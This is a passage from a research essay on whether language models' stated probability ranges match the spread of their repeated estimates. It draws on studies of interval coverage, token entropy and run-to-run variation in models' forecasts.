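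| Model | Within-answer spread | Average difference between two direct answers | Rough run-to-run standard deviation | Within-answer spread divided by run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.1 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 7.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

So the lists were about two to four times as wide as the variation between calls. The conversion from average difference to standard deviation could be well off if the answers are far from normally distributed. Because the variance is half the average squared difference, an average difference of 9.6 points is compatible with any standard deviation from 6.8 to 22 points. The standard deviation would reach 22 only if every change were a jump between 0 and 100 percent.

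Temperature explains part of the gap for the two local models, which Jhang ran at 0.6. Lowering the temperature from 1 to $T$ multiplies the standard deviation of a normal distribution by $\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.77 here. If these models write their number without reasoning first, their direct answers at temperature 1 would have standard deviations of about 11 and 9 points, still well below 16.1 and 18.3. Jhang ran gpt-6.1-sol through a coding program that doesn't show its sampling settings, so its spread can't be corrected in the same way.

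The weighted means of two repeated lists differed by an average of 7.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 9.5 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.0 for gpt-6.1-sol. These differences are slightly smaller than those between two direct answers for Qwen3-8B and gpt-6.1-sol, and larger for OLMo-2-7B. If five listed estimates were as good as five independent direct answers, averaging them would cut the difference by more than half. With only 20 scenes, none of the three changes means much, but there is no sign of an improvement that large.

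For four more configurations, Jhang reports repeat differences only for directional movement, which is half the gap between the estimate after the strengthening sentence and the estimate after the weakening one. The independent errors in those two estimates partly cancel, so the repeat difference must be divided by 0.80 instead of 1.13 to get the standard deviation of one estimate. The result is about 7 points for gpt-oss-120b (within-answer spread 14.0), 2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (6.3), and 3 and 2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort (7.5 for both). Across all seven configurations, the three with within-answer spreads above 10 points also had the least stable answers.

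This is some evidence that the two spreads are related, but the three unstable models are all open-weight and the four stable ones are all commercial, so almost any difference between the two groups could explain the pattern. A better test would be to check whether a single model's repeated answers differ most on the scenes where its lists are widest. Jhang doesn't report that correlation, and two calls for each of 20 scenes would give a very noisy estimate of it.

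### Listing changes the estimates too

Tomasz's case, where the list's average nearly equals the direct answer, isn't typical. When asked for one number, models often answer near the ends of the scale. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, 30 percent of Qwen3-8B's direct answers, 42 percent of OLMo-2-7B's and 25 percent of gpt-6.1-sol's were either 5 percent or lower or 95 percent or higher. For the weighted means of the models' lists, the shares in those ranges were 4, 5 and 14 percent, respectively.

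The lists of the two small models also responded less to new information. A sentence of new information moved Qwen3-8B's direct estimate by 18.6 points in the expected direction on average, but it moved the mean of its list by only 10.7. For OLMo-2-7B, the direct estimate moved by 20.0 points and the list's mean by 6.3, while the estimate with the highest weight moved even less. The gap was smaller for gpt-6.1-sol, at 25.3 points for the direct estimate and 22.8 for the list's mean. Because the small models' lists are centered in different places from their direct answers and react differently to evidence, it is hard to treat the lists as showing the variation behind those answers.

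Some lists look like a set of separate possibilities. In one item, an older woman is using a computer, and the new sentence places her at a counter in an Apple store. Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed 15, 20, 12, 25 and 8 percent, with a spread of 5.4 points. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model from Google, also gave its highest weight to 15 percent, but its list included 35 percent with a weight of 0.30 and 55 percent with a weight of 0.15, and the spread was 20.5 points. Jhang interprets the lower value as the estimate if she is trying a display computer, and the higher ones as estimates if she has brought in her own laptop for repair. If that is right, Gemma's list is a precise mixture, with a weight for each explanation and a probability under that explanation. Claude's list looks more like one estimate with a margin of error.

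### Facts, hearsay and the width of the list

If the spread of estimates within one answer measures uncertainty, it should usually shrink when the model is given relevant information, and shrink less when that information is hearsay. Jhang tested this by introducing the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang thought of this analysis after seeing the main results, so it was exploratory.

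In nine of the 15 configurations, the spread narrowed after a stated fact and was wider after hearsay than after the fact. In gpt-6.1-sol, for example, the spread started at 9.2 points, fell by 1.6 points after a fact, and was 0.7 points wider after hearsay than after the fact. The nine include all five configurations that Jhang ran through agent programs. In those five, the spread fell by 10 to 18 percent after a fact and was 6 to 11 percent wider after hearsay than after the same fact.

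The other six were Qwen3-8B (both on the local computer and through a commercial service), OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Xing4.0-29B. On the local computer, Qwen3-8B's lists barely changed after a fact and were 2.1 points narrower after hearsay. Qwen3.5-4B's lists were 1.2 points wider after a fact. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4-9B showed the expected pattern and Xing4.0-29B, with three times as many parameters, did not.

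A simpler explanation fits both the successes and the failures. Estimates near 0 or 100 percent have less room to spread, and informative sentences push estimates toward those ends. Suppose the spread is proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the mean as a fraction, as it is for Beta distributions with a fixed $\alpha + \beta$. If a fact moves the mean from 50 to 75 percent, the spread narrows by 13 percent. If hearsay moves the mean only to 70 percent, the spread is 6 percent wider than it is with the fact. Both figures are close to what Jhang found, although the calculation includes no increase in the model's certainty about its estimate.

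If the same explanation is right, models whose lists move little should also show little narrowing. Adding Jhang's figures for direct movement and for the effect of listing gives the movement of each configuration's weighted mean. The mean moved between 13 and 25 points in the nine configurations with the expected pattern, and between 6 and 14 in the six without it. So the small models may fail to show the pattern less because of how they represent uncertainty than because their lists respond little to evidence. Comparing only answers with similar means would show how much of the pattern remains.

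Jhang also found that in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, scenes with wider initial lists tended to have larger movements, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.31. A mixture should behave this way, because wider mixtures respond more to the same evidence. The result resembles Carr's point about ignorance, that an exact opinion with little support changes more easily in response to new evidence. However, the correlations are modest, and in the other four configurations for which Jhang calculated them, they were between 0.08 and 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero.

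### What the weights and the number tokens add

In another experiment, Jhang varied the answer format for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on 30 scenes with five prompts each. The table gives the average spread within an answer, in points, and the entropy of the distribution over number tokens where the model writes its first percentage.

| Format | Spread, GPT-4o mini | Spread, GPT-4.1 mini | Entropy, GPT-4o mini | Entropy, GPT-4.1 mini |
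|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | – | – | 0.77 bits | 0.65 bits |
| A few sentences of reasoning, then one estimate | – | – | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Five estimates with weights | 15.2 | 22.3 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| Five with weights that need not sum to 1 | 15.4 | 19.1 | 1.45 | 0.96 |
| Five without weights | 6.6 | 7.9 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Five with weights, as bare data with no prose | 19.7 | 20.5 | 1.40 | 1.33 |

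Removing the request for weights from the prompt, while keeping the questions, models and number of estimates the same, cut the spread by more than half in one model and by nearly two thirds in the other. Asking for weights implies that the estimates should differ enough for weights to matter, which may have led the models to spread them out. Whatever the cause, spreads of 22 points in one format and 8 in another can't both measure the same property of the model's opinion about the scene.

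The companion paper separates the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. On probability problems with a known correct answer, Jhang found that asking for weights and applying them increased the average error by 2.75 points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. Ignoring the weights in the same answers changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the models listing different estimates when the prompt asked for weights.

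Entropy measures how many values compete for a place in the text. If the model gives number $i$ the probability $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero bits when one number is certain and one bit when two numbers are equally likely. The harbor example's distribution, with 0.5 on "40", 0.3 on "45" and 0.1 each on "35" and "50", has an entropy of 1.69 bits. When *Hearsay or Fact?* asked for one estimate, the two models' average entropies were both below one bit.

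Entropy can't be converted to a standard deviation, because it ignores how far apart the numbers are. An even choice between 40 and 45 has the same entropy, one bit, as an even choice between 0 and 100. Number-token entropy and within-answer spread also didn't rise and fall together when the format changed, as they should have if they measured the same uncertainty. When Jhang dropped the weights, GPT-4o mini's spread fell by more than half while its entropy stayed almost the same, and GPT-4.1 mini's entropy went up.

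That last result is weakly supported because GPT-4.1 mini often drafted its estimates in prose before copying them into the required format. The numbers in the final list were then almost fully predictable, with an average raw entropy of 0.12 bits in the standard weighted format. Jhang excluded answers with almost no entropy, which left only 25 of the 150 answers in that format. The copying is an extreme case of how narrow a number-token distribution can be once earlier text in the answer has largely determined the number. The token probabilities in the final list alone would suggest almost no uncertainty, although the listed estimates had a spread of 22 points.

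Jhang leaves a full comparison between the spread of listed estimates and number-token probabilities to future work on open models, where researchers can read the whole distribution. The existing data cover only two closed models and 30 scenes.

### Repeating and rewording forecasts

gpt-6.1-sol's estimated run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points matches the typical figure in Fezzi's audit of cancer-trial forecasts, although the questions were very different. Fezzi also collected the forecasts twice, about a week apart, with slightly different prompts and through different services. For individual trials, the correlation between the two sets of forecasts was 0.96 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

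DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100 on about a fifth of the repeated trials. Fezzi found that it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85 percent of all the trials. If such a model wrote "30 to 60 percent" for a trial and then alternated between 0 and 100, every repeated estimate would lie outside the stated range. The average of those estimates could still fall inside the range, so checking only the average could miss the mismatch.

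Forecasts can also vary little between runs even when the reasoning behind them changes. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* lists factors that bear on an event and gives each a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the factor favors one outcome over the other. Across five runs on each of 50 events, the standard deviation of the forecasts was below 10 points for at least 94 percent of events. The runs often described the same factor in different words. In a forecast about a price, for example, one factor appeared as both "pinning at the 320 threshold on expiry" and "expiration-day 320 strike magnet." When the researchers grouped these descriptions, the factor consistently favored the same outcome in only 86 to 88 percent of groups. In the rest, the factor favored an outcome in one run and counted against it in another, and most of that disagreement does not show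 in the final probabilities.

Few studies directly measure how much a model's forecasts vary when the question is paraphrased. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, such as heart disease or diabetes, using 200 cases in each of four tasks and five repeats per case. A second prompt asked for the same probability but also said that squared error would determine the score, so it was more than a paraphrase. For GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort) and DeepSeek-R1, changing the prompt moved the estimates by about as much as the standard deviation of repeated answers to the original prompt. It moved Llama 4 Scout's estimates much more.

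The comparison is even more favorable to the first two models than it looks. Yamin and colleagues measure the effect of the new prompt as a root-mean-square difference between pairs of answers. On that measure, two answers to an identical prompt already differ by $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) standard deviations, so a difference of about one standard deviation shows no visible effect of the changed prompt. Llama's answers shifted more, so not all language models are this stable.

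Dixon tested wording differently, by reading the probabilities a model gives to phrases instead of asking it for a percentage. Dixon found that ordinary paraphrases made little difference, but changing the order of the evidence could matter. This suggests that forecasts, which often rest on several news items, could also vary with the order of those items. For example, a model may give the same answer to "Will the harbor reopen?" and "Will ships be able to dock again?" but change it when the weather report comes before the repair schedule.

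The largest effects of wording appear in studies of answers rather than probabilities. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, dropped those too close to the original wording, and checked the rest with both GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less. In the worst combination of model and dataset, however, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings on 23 percent of questions, and up to 47 percent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

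These figures can't be converted into a measure of how much stated probabilities vary across paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues always took the model's most likely output, so a tiny shift in probability between two nearly equal answers could change the result. Their finding does weaken one common argument that forecasts are stable. If rewording can change many individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged, similar average scores across forecasting prompts don't establish that the individual forecasts stayed the same.

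### Uncertainty and repeated choices in people

In people, the link between stated uncertainty and variation in repeated answers is better established. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, ran experiments with more than 3,000 participants on valuing lotteries, estimating probabilities and forecasting economic variables. In the probability task, a computer picks one of two bags of colored balls and draws a ball from it. Suppose the computer picks bag A with probability 0.3, three quarters of A's balls are red, and one quarter of bag B's are. After a red ball, the correct probability of bag A is

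$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 0.5625$$

or about 56 percent. Participants gave their own estimate and then said how certain they were that the correct one lay within a percentage point of it. An earlier version of the experiment asked for something very close to a stated range. Participants moved a slider to complete the sentence "I am certain that the optimal guess is between a and b", and each step widened the range by a point on both sides. The main results were similar for the two versions.

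Enke and Graeber report that people's stated uncertainty was strongly correlated with how much their decisions varied when they faced the same problem again. Stated uncertainty also rose when the researchers made the problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions. So people seem to be somewhat aware of how noisy their own judgments are, and can express this as a number or a range. But the correlation doesn't show that their ranges had the right width.

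The human ranges also express doubt about whether the person's estimate is the right one given the information they have. In the bag task, anyone could calculate the correct probability from the instructions, so the range is an interval for that number. Even when Enke and Graeber asked about the stock market, they asked how close the person's estimate was to the best one given what that person knew. Someone who knows almost nothing about stocks could truthfully report no uncertainty of this kind. This doubt is close to Carr's picture, in which a person has an exact credence and doubts whether it is the rational one. It differs from the imprecision Joyce has in mind, which comes from thin evidence and would remain even if the person reasoned perfectly.

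Language models might show the same link for the same reason, stating wide ranges on problems where their reasoning often goes wrong and repeated answers disagree. A question about a coin of unknown bias would help separate doubt caused by error-prone reasoning from doubt caused by thin evidence. The reasoning is easy, so repeated answers should stay near 50 percent, but there is so little evidence that a model with a credal set might state a range of 0 to 100 percent.

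## Stated intervals and sampling spread as signs of error

If a model's stated ranges and run-to-run spreads reflect how little it knows, they should be widest on the questions where it makes the largest errors. Intervals for quantities are the easiest to check.

### Written intervals and token probabilities on the same questions

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *LLMs are Overconfident* using FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions from a school competition called the Science Olympiad. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, here 13 (ten trillion pennies). They used 500 questions to adjust their methods and another 500 to test them.

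The model must give an interval at a given confidence level, from 90 to 99.8 percent, with whole-number powers of ten as endpoints. It may reason briefly first. The main test covered GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. On average, their 99 percent intervals contained the true answer only 65 percent of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed this share, known as coverage.

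For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from token probabilities. They asked the model for a single integer, took the 20 most probable first tokens, and rescaled the probabilities of the integers among them to add up to one. Then they collected integers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the target.

| Target | Coverage of written intervals | Coverage from token probabilities |
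|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 63 percent | 85 percent |
| 95 percent | 59 percent | 89 percent |
| 99 percent | 64 percent | 90 percent |

Intervals can reach high coverage just by being wide, so Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing. Lower scores are better. The penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance of the miss, where $\alpha$ is the share of answers that should fall outside the interval (0.1 for a 90 percent interval). If a model gives 3 to 5 as its range of powers of ten and the true power is 8, it scores $2 + 20 \times 3 = 62$ for a 90 percent interval and 602 for a 99 percent one. The token method improved the score from 238 to 191 at the 99 percent target and from 56 to 53 at 95 percent. At 90 percent it worsened the score from 28 to 33, because the added width outweighed the reduction in penalties from extra coverage.

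GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have assigned some token probability to answers that its written intervals excluded. But the model could reason before it wrote an interval, whereas the researchers read the token probabilities at the very start of an answer. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first narrows the distribution over score tokens, so reasoning could explain part of the gap. Reading the token probabilities after the same reasoning that precedes the interval would remove this difference.

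### Newer models

The models in FermiEval are now old. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of news articles, and the prompt asked for 90 percent intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4 at 75.3 percent. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5 percent.

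Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than their predecessors, so the problem seems to be shrinking. But the two benchmarks contain different questions, so comparing them can't measure the progress. Unlike the models in FermiEval, the three that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels widened their intervals when the prompt asked for a higher level, though not by enough.

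A model's stated range may also depend on whether the prompt specifies a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the level out, coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Requests for a probability range often omit the level too, so the width of a range like "30 to 60 percent" may depend on a default confidence level.

Qin and Andriushchenko found that every model's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger. However, they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can create this pattern by itself. Suppose a model gives a range of 900 to 1,400 for the number of ships that used a harbor. If the true number is 1,000, the relative width is 0.5 and the relative error of the midpoint is 0.15. If the true number is 100, these rise to 5 and 10.5, although the model's range is the same.

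Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, avoided this problem by ranking a model's answers by uncertainty and by accuracy. They asked for a full distribution over each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. A wider distribution was a good sign of lower accuracy for health statistics, but not a reliable one for company funding or salaries. Changing the temperature, the system prompt or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference to the quality of the answers.

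### A window on a wider distribution

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the intervals are narrow because a model has a suitably wide distribution for the answer but uses only part of it at a time. They propose that in each query the model uses a window that holds a fixed share $\beta$ of the distribution's probability, and treats this window as the whole distribution. The window's position changes at random between queries, with every position equally likely.

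Suppose the full distribution is uniform from 0 to 1 and the window holds 0.6 of the probability. The window starts at some point $I$ between 0 and 0.4 and ends at $I + 0.6$. To give a 90 percent interval, the model leaves out 5 percent of the window's probability at each end, which is $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$. The limits are

$$L = I + 0.03, \qquad U = I + 0.57$$

The stated width is always 0.54, while a 90 percent interval for the full distribution would be 0.90 wide.

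Over many queries, the lower limits spread evenly from 0.03 to 0.43, so their 5th percentile is $0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.05$. The upper limits spread evenly from 0.57 to 0.97, so their 95th percentile is $0.57 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.95$. These are exactly the correct limits. Averaging wouldn't work, because it gives 0.23 and 0.77, which are still only 0.54 apart.

The size of the window makes no difference to the pooled result. The lowest possible lower limit is at $\alpha\beta/2$, and the lower limits spread over a length of $1-\beta$, so the percentile that the researcher needs is

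$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The same calculation works for other continuous distributions if $L$ and $U$ are percentiles instead of values. A researcher could therefore recover the limits of the full distribution without knowing how much of that distribution the model uses in each query.

The hypothesis would also explain why coverage stays flat. If the true answers are distributed as the full distribution implies, an interval's coverage is its target times $\beta$. For a window of 0.6, that gives 54 percent at the 90 percent target and 59 percent at the 99 percent target. Dividing GPT-4o-mini's observed coverage by its targets gives windows of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.65, which are close enough to fit a single value. The same division gives 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested on different questions. However, a model that wrote roughly the same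 interval whatever level the prompt asked for would also have flat coverage, even without a wider distribution.

Epstein and colleagues connect the window to written reasoning, which commits the model to one line of thought. In the earlier harbor example, some runs discussed the repair crews and ended near 55 percent, while others discussed the weather and ended near 35 percent. The number-token distribution at the end of each run had an entropy of 0.57 bits, but the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.57 bits, so each run showed only part of the variation. However, the pooling calculation requires even movement, and the harbor runs jump between two separate clusters.

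### What repeated intervals would show

The window hypothesis predicts that each stated interval is too narrow and that its position varies from run to run. In the uniform example, each limit would have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.12. The model's uncertainty would then be visible in the variation across answers, even if each answer looked confident.

To test this, a researcher could send each question to a model 50 times in new conversations and record both limits each time. If the hypothesis is right, the two limits should rise and fall together, and pooling them by percentiles, but not averaging them, should bring coverage close to 90 percent. In the uniform example, 50 queries would locate the pooled lower limit to within about 0.01. For bell-shaped distributions, the researcher could also check whether intervals from the edge are wider than those from the middle. With a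 normal distribution and a window of 0.6, a 90 percent interval from the edge would be about 39 percent wider. The questions would need a finer scale than whole powers of ten, or rounding could hide these changes.

Epstein and colleagues describe a method that uses repeated answers, but they didn't run it because of the cost of so much sampling. The part of their hypothesis that sets it apart from simpler explanations is therefore untested. If a model gave nearly the same narrow interval 50 times, pooling those intervals would not widen the range much, and the hypothesis would fail.

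Other experiments suggest that this could happen. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models asked to generate people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm produced standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm. When requests shared no context, 10 of the 11 models failed every statistical test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94 percent of calls gave the same option when all options should have been equally likely. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites this gap between describing probabilities and sampling from them as a reason not to substitute one for the other.

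Imitating a random process is a different task from estimating an unknown number, so these results don't refute the hypothesis, but they cast doubt on its assumption that the window is equally likely to be anywhere. If the window in the uniform example always started between 0.15 and 0.25, the pooled limits would be 0.185 and 0.815. That interval would contain 63 percent of the full distribution instead of 90 percent.

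Psychologists have proposed a similar explanation for people. According to *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), people accurately describe the sample of information they have, but uncritically assume that the population has the same properties. Small samples usually miss the extremes. If models behaved like this, the share of the distribution inside their intervals would vary between answers, whereas a window always holds the same share. Repeated intervals could therefore also distinguish the two explanations.

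### Which uncertainty predicts forecasting errors

Dai and colleagues compared how well three measures of uncertainty predict error in event forecasts. They used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B. For the first measure, they prompted each model for a probability and then for its confidence in that probability, from 0 to 1. The second was the variance of repeated forecasts at temperature 1, with three runs for Claude and ten for the other models. The third was the variance of the distribution from their trained calibrator. For each measure, they ranked the questions by uncertainty and plotted the average Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

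Higher self-reported confidence did not generally go with lower error. The variance of repeated forecasts was a better guide to error, but it distinguished less well among the most uncertain questions. Error rose most consistently with the calibrator's variance. Dai and colleagues show these results only as smoothed curves, without correlations, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

Dai and colleagues' self-reported measure was a single confidence number, not a lower and an upper probability. Its failure therefore doesn't show that stated ranges would fail, and Yang and colleagues found that the width of such ranges helped identify wrong answers to factual questions. Dai and colleagues also used only one wording, while *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence changes with the format of the request.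 Their sampling measure was limited too, because a standard deviation from three runs is typically off by about half, and the variance is zero when all the runs return the same round number.

There is a more basic difficulty in using Brier scores to judge these measures. If events with a forecast of $m$ happen a share $m$ of the time, the expected Brier score is

$$m(1-m)^2 + (1-m)m^2 = m(1-m)$$

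This expected error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent and 0.09 for one of 10 percent. The variance of a Beta distribution is $m(1-m)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the distribution's parameters. If $\alpha+\beta$ were the same for every question, the calibrator's variance would rank the questions exactly by their expected error, even though it contained no information beyond the forecast. The actual calibrator mixes five Beta distributions and can vary their widths, but some of its success probably comes from the variance's dependence on the forecast.

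The variance of repeated forecasts also tends to be larger near 50 percent, but honest confidence in a probability doesn't depend on how close that probability is to 50 percent. If a coin is known to be fair, a model should report full confidence in its forecast of 50 percent, and the forecast's Brier score will be 0.25 whichever side comes up.

The formula has no term for the width of a mixture, for the same reason that single outcomes can't reveal a Beta distribution's width. Suppose a model forecasts 40 percent for two groups of events, with a narrow mixture for one group and a wide one for the other. If 40 percent of the events in each group happen, both groups have an average Brier score of 0.24, even if the widths are accurate. Among events with the same forecast, width can predict error only if the forecasts are miscalibrated in at least one group, for example if the model's forecasts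 are too extreme when its mixture is wide.

### How much of the error is random variation

Run-to-run variation also adds to the error directly, so it can predict mistakes even when it doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. If a model's repeated forecasts for an event have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected Brier score of a single forecast is $\sigma^2 higher than the score of their long-run average. Averaging $n$ forecasts lowers the expected score by $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$.

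In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from a system that combines GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. By the formula, the average variance between runs was about 0.011, or about 7 percent of a single forecast's error. This corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, much more than the median of about 2 points that Fezzi found for cancer trials. One reason may be that a few unstable questions can greatly raise an average of variances while having little effect on a median.

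Averaging also reduced the squared inconsistency between the system's forecasts for an event and for its negation by 76 percent. So if a model gives a 45 percent chance that the harbor reopens and a 65 percent chance that it stays closed, the extra 10 points may come only from noise in the two answers, not from a lasting inconsistency in its forecasts.

A model's stated confidence also varies between runs. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) measured this variation for six combinations of model and test, along with how much the stated confidence improved another method of detecting wrong answers. For Claude on the exam MMLU-Pro, the repeated ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.021 and raised the AUROC by 0.112, the largest gain. For Claude on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the standard deviation was 0.127, the highest of the six, and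 the gain was 0.006. Six combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it would make sense to repeat requests for stated ranges as well as for point estimates.

### From quantities to probabilities

Percentages of a population lie between ordinary quantities and the probabilities of single events. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate such percentages, including the share of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, as well as averages such as salaries, each with a 95 percent interval. Across all 400 questions, the intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. More reasoning generally widened the intervals but did not significantly improve their coverage.

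If someone picks a German at random, the share of Germans with a trait is also the probability that this person has it. An interval for the share is therefore a range for a probability, and researchers can check it against survey data. They can't do this for the harbor's reopening, because there is no such population to survey. But even for the share, the interval's "95 percent" refers to weights on the possible shares, so the format already assumes a precise mixture.

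Models that give overly narrow intervals for quantities may not give overly narrow ranges for probabilities. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that people's probability judgments can be fairly realistic even though the intervals they produce are extremely overconfident. Models might show the same difference, so the low coverage in FermiEval is not evidence that a range of "30 to 60 percent" is too narrow.

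The window hypothesis needs changes before it can apply to a credal set. A window that holds 60 percent of the probability makes sense for a mixture but not for a credal set, because the members of a credal set have no weights. The revised hypothesis could be that each query reaches only some of the members. A model whose credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 might then write "30 to 50 percent" in one run and "40 to 60 percent" in another. The natural way to pool those ranges would be to take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, rather than percentiles. Since a mixture and a credal set could both produce narrow ranges that move between runs, the movement alone wouldn't show which one the model has.

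### Accurate widths without a matching opinion

Researchers can give a model's intervals the right coverage without learning anything about the model's own uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction to do this. They measured how far the true answers lay outside the model's intervals on the 500 training questions, found the distance that would have covered 99 percent of them, and extended both ends of every test interval by that distance. Coverage then came close to the target. The added distance was the same for every question, and calculating it required the true answers to the training questions.

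Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each interval in proportion to its original width. They report multipliers of 2 to 5, but their formula extends the new interval by that many original widths on each side of the estimate, making it 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. The corrected intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, but they were very different from the intervals the model had written.

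The calibrator in Dai and colleagues' experiment is another example. It was trained on human forecasts and had no access to the first model's internal confidence, but its variance tracked that model's errors more consistently than the model's own reports did.

A language model might have learned only to write wide ranges for wars and narrow ones for scheduled votes. If wars are harder to forecast, the width of its ranges would still predict its errors, whether it had a credal set, a precise mixture or no opinion about the particular war.

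Weather forecasters face a related problem when they use the spread among many simulations to measure uncertainty. In a reliable set of simulations, the average variance should match the average squared error of their mean, after a correction for the number of simulations. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that this match isn't enough to establish reliability. For example, if the correct variance is 4 every day, a system that gives 2 on half the days and 6 on the others matches on average but is wrong every day. Even a set with the right spread every day shows uncertainty only as a whole, because each simulation predicts one exact temperature.

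## What agreement and mismatch would show

A match between a model's stated range and the spread of its repeated estimates doesn't show what kind of opinion the model has, because several different states could produce that match.

### Five hypotheses

Suppose a model writes "30 to 60 percent" for the chance that the harbor reopens. The range might come from a credal set or from a precise mixture, but knowing which would not tell us how the model picks a single number when asked for one. With a credal set, it could always give the midpoint or give a different member of the set each time. With a mixture, it could always give the average or draw a value in proportion to the weights.

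The model might instead have one precise credence, say 42 percent, while sampling and rounding scatter the written numbers around it. The stated range must then reflect something other than the credence, such as the size of the scatter or a tendency to avoid sounding too exact.

The model may also have no stable credence before someone asks. It would then compute an estimate when it reads the prompt, and details of the prompt would affect the result. One wording might lead to 42 percent and another to 55, and neither would reflect an opinion the model already had. Repeated answers to a single wording could still be very consistent.

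Finally, the model may write "30 to 60 percent" out of learned habit, because people write such ranges about harbors and storms, regardless of how much its own point estimates vary. This would explain only the range, so the model could still have a precise credence behind its point estimates.

| Hypothesis | Stated range | Run-to-run spread | Paraphrase spread | Number-token distribution | Effect of temperature |
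|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set | Limits of the set, similar on every request | Near zero if a fixed rule picks the number; up to the full range if runs pick different members | Small, unless wording changes which member the model picks | One peak under a fixed rule; otherwise broad, with weights that are not part of the opinion | Changes the spread of estimates but not the set |
| Precise mixture | Covers most of the weight | Matches the range if runs draw from the mixture; near zero if each run gives the average | Small | Follows the weights, or peaks at the average | Sampled frequencies can follow the weights only near temperature 1 |
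| Precise credence, noisy output | Narrow, or about as wide as the noise | Scatter around one value | Small, because averages agree | One peak near the credence | Scatter disappears at zero, and all wordings give nearly the same number |
| No stable credence | Moves with the wording | Small or large | Large | Moves with the wording | Wordings still disagree at zero |
| Learned habit | A few common widths, depending on topic and phrasing | Unrelated to the range | Unrelated to the range | Peaks at round numbers | Low temperature makes the most common range even more common |

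Paraphrasing the question is the best way to tell noise from the absence of a stable credence. A researcher can't use the table to tell a credal set from a mixture without already knowing how the model generates its numbers.

### The argument from agreement

If a model's ranges turned out to be as wide as the spread of its estimates, a defender of credal sets might argue as follows:

1. The stated range and the spread of repeated estimates have the same width.
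2. The best explanation is that one underlying state produces both.
3. That state is a credal set.

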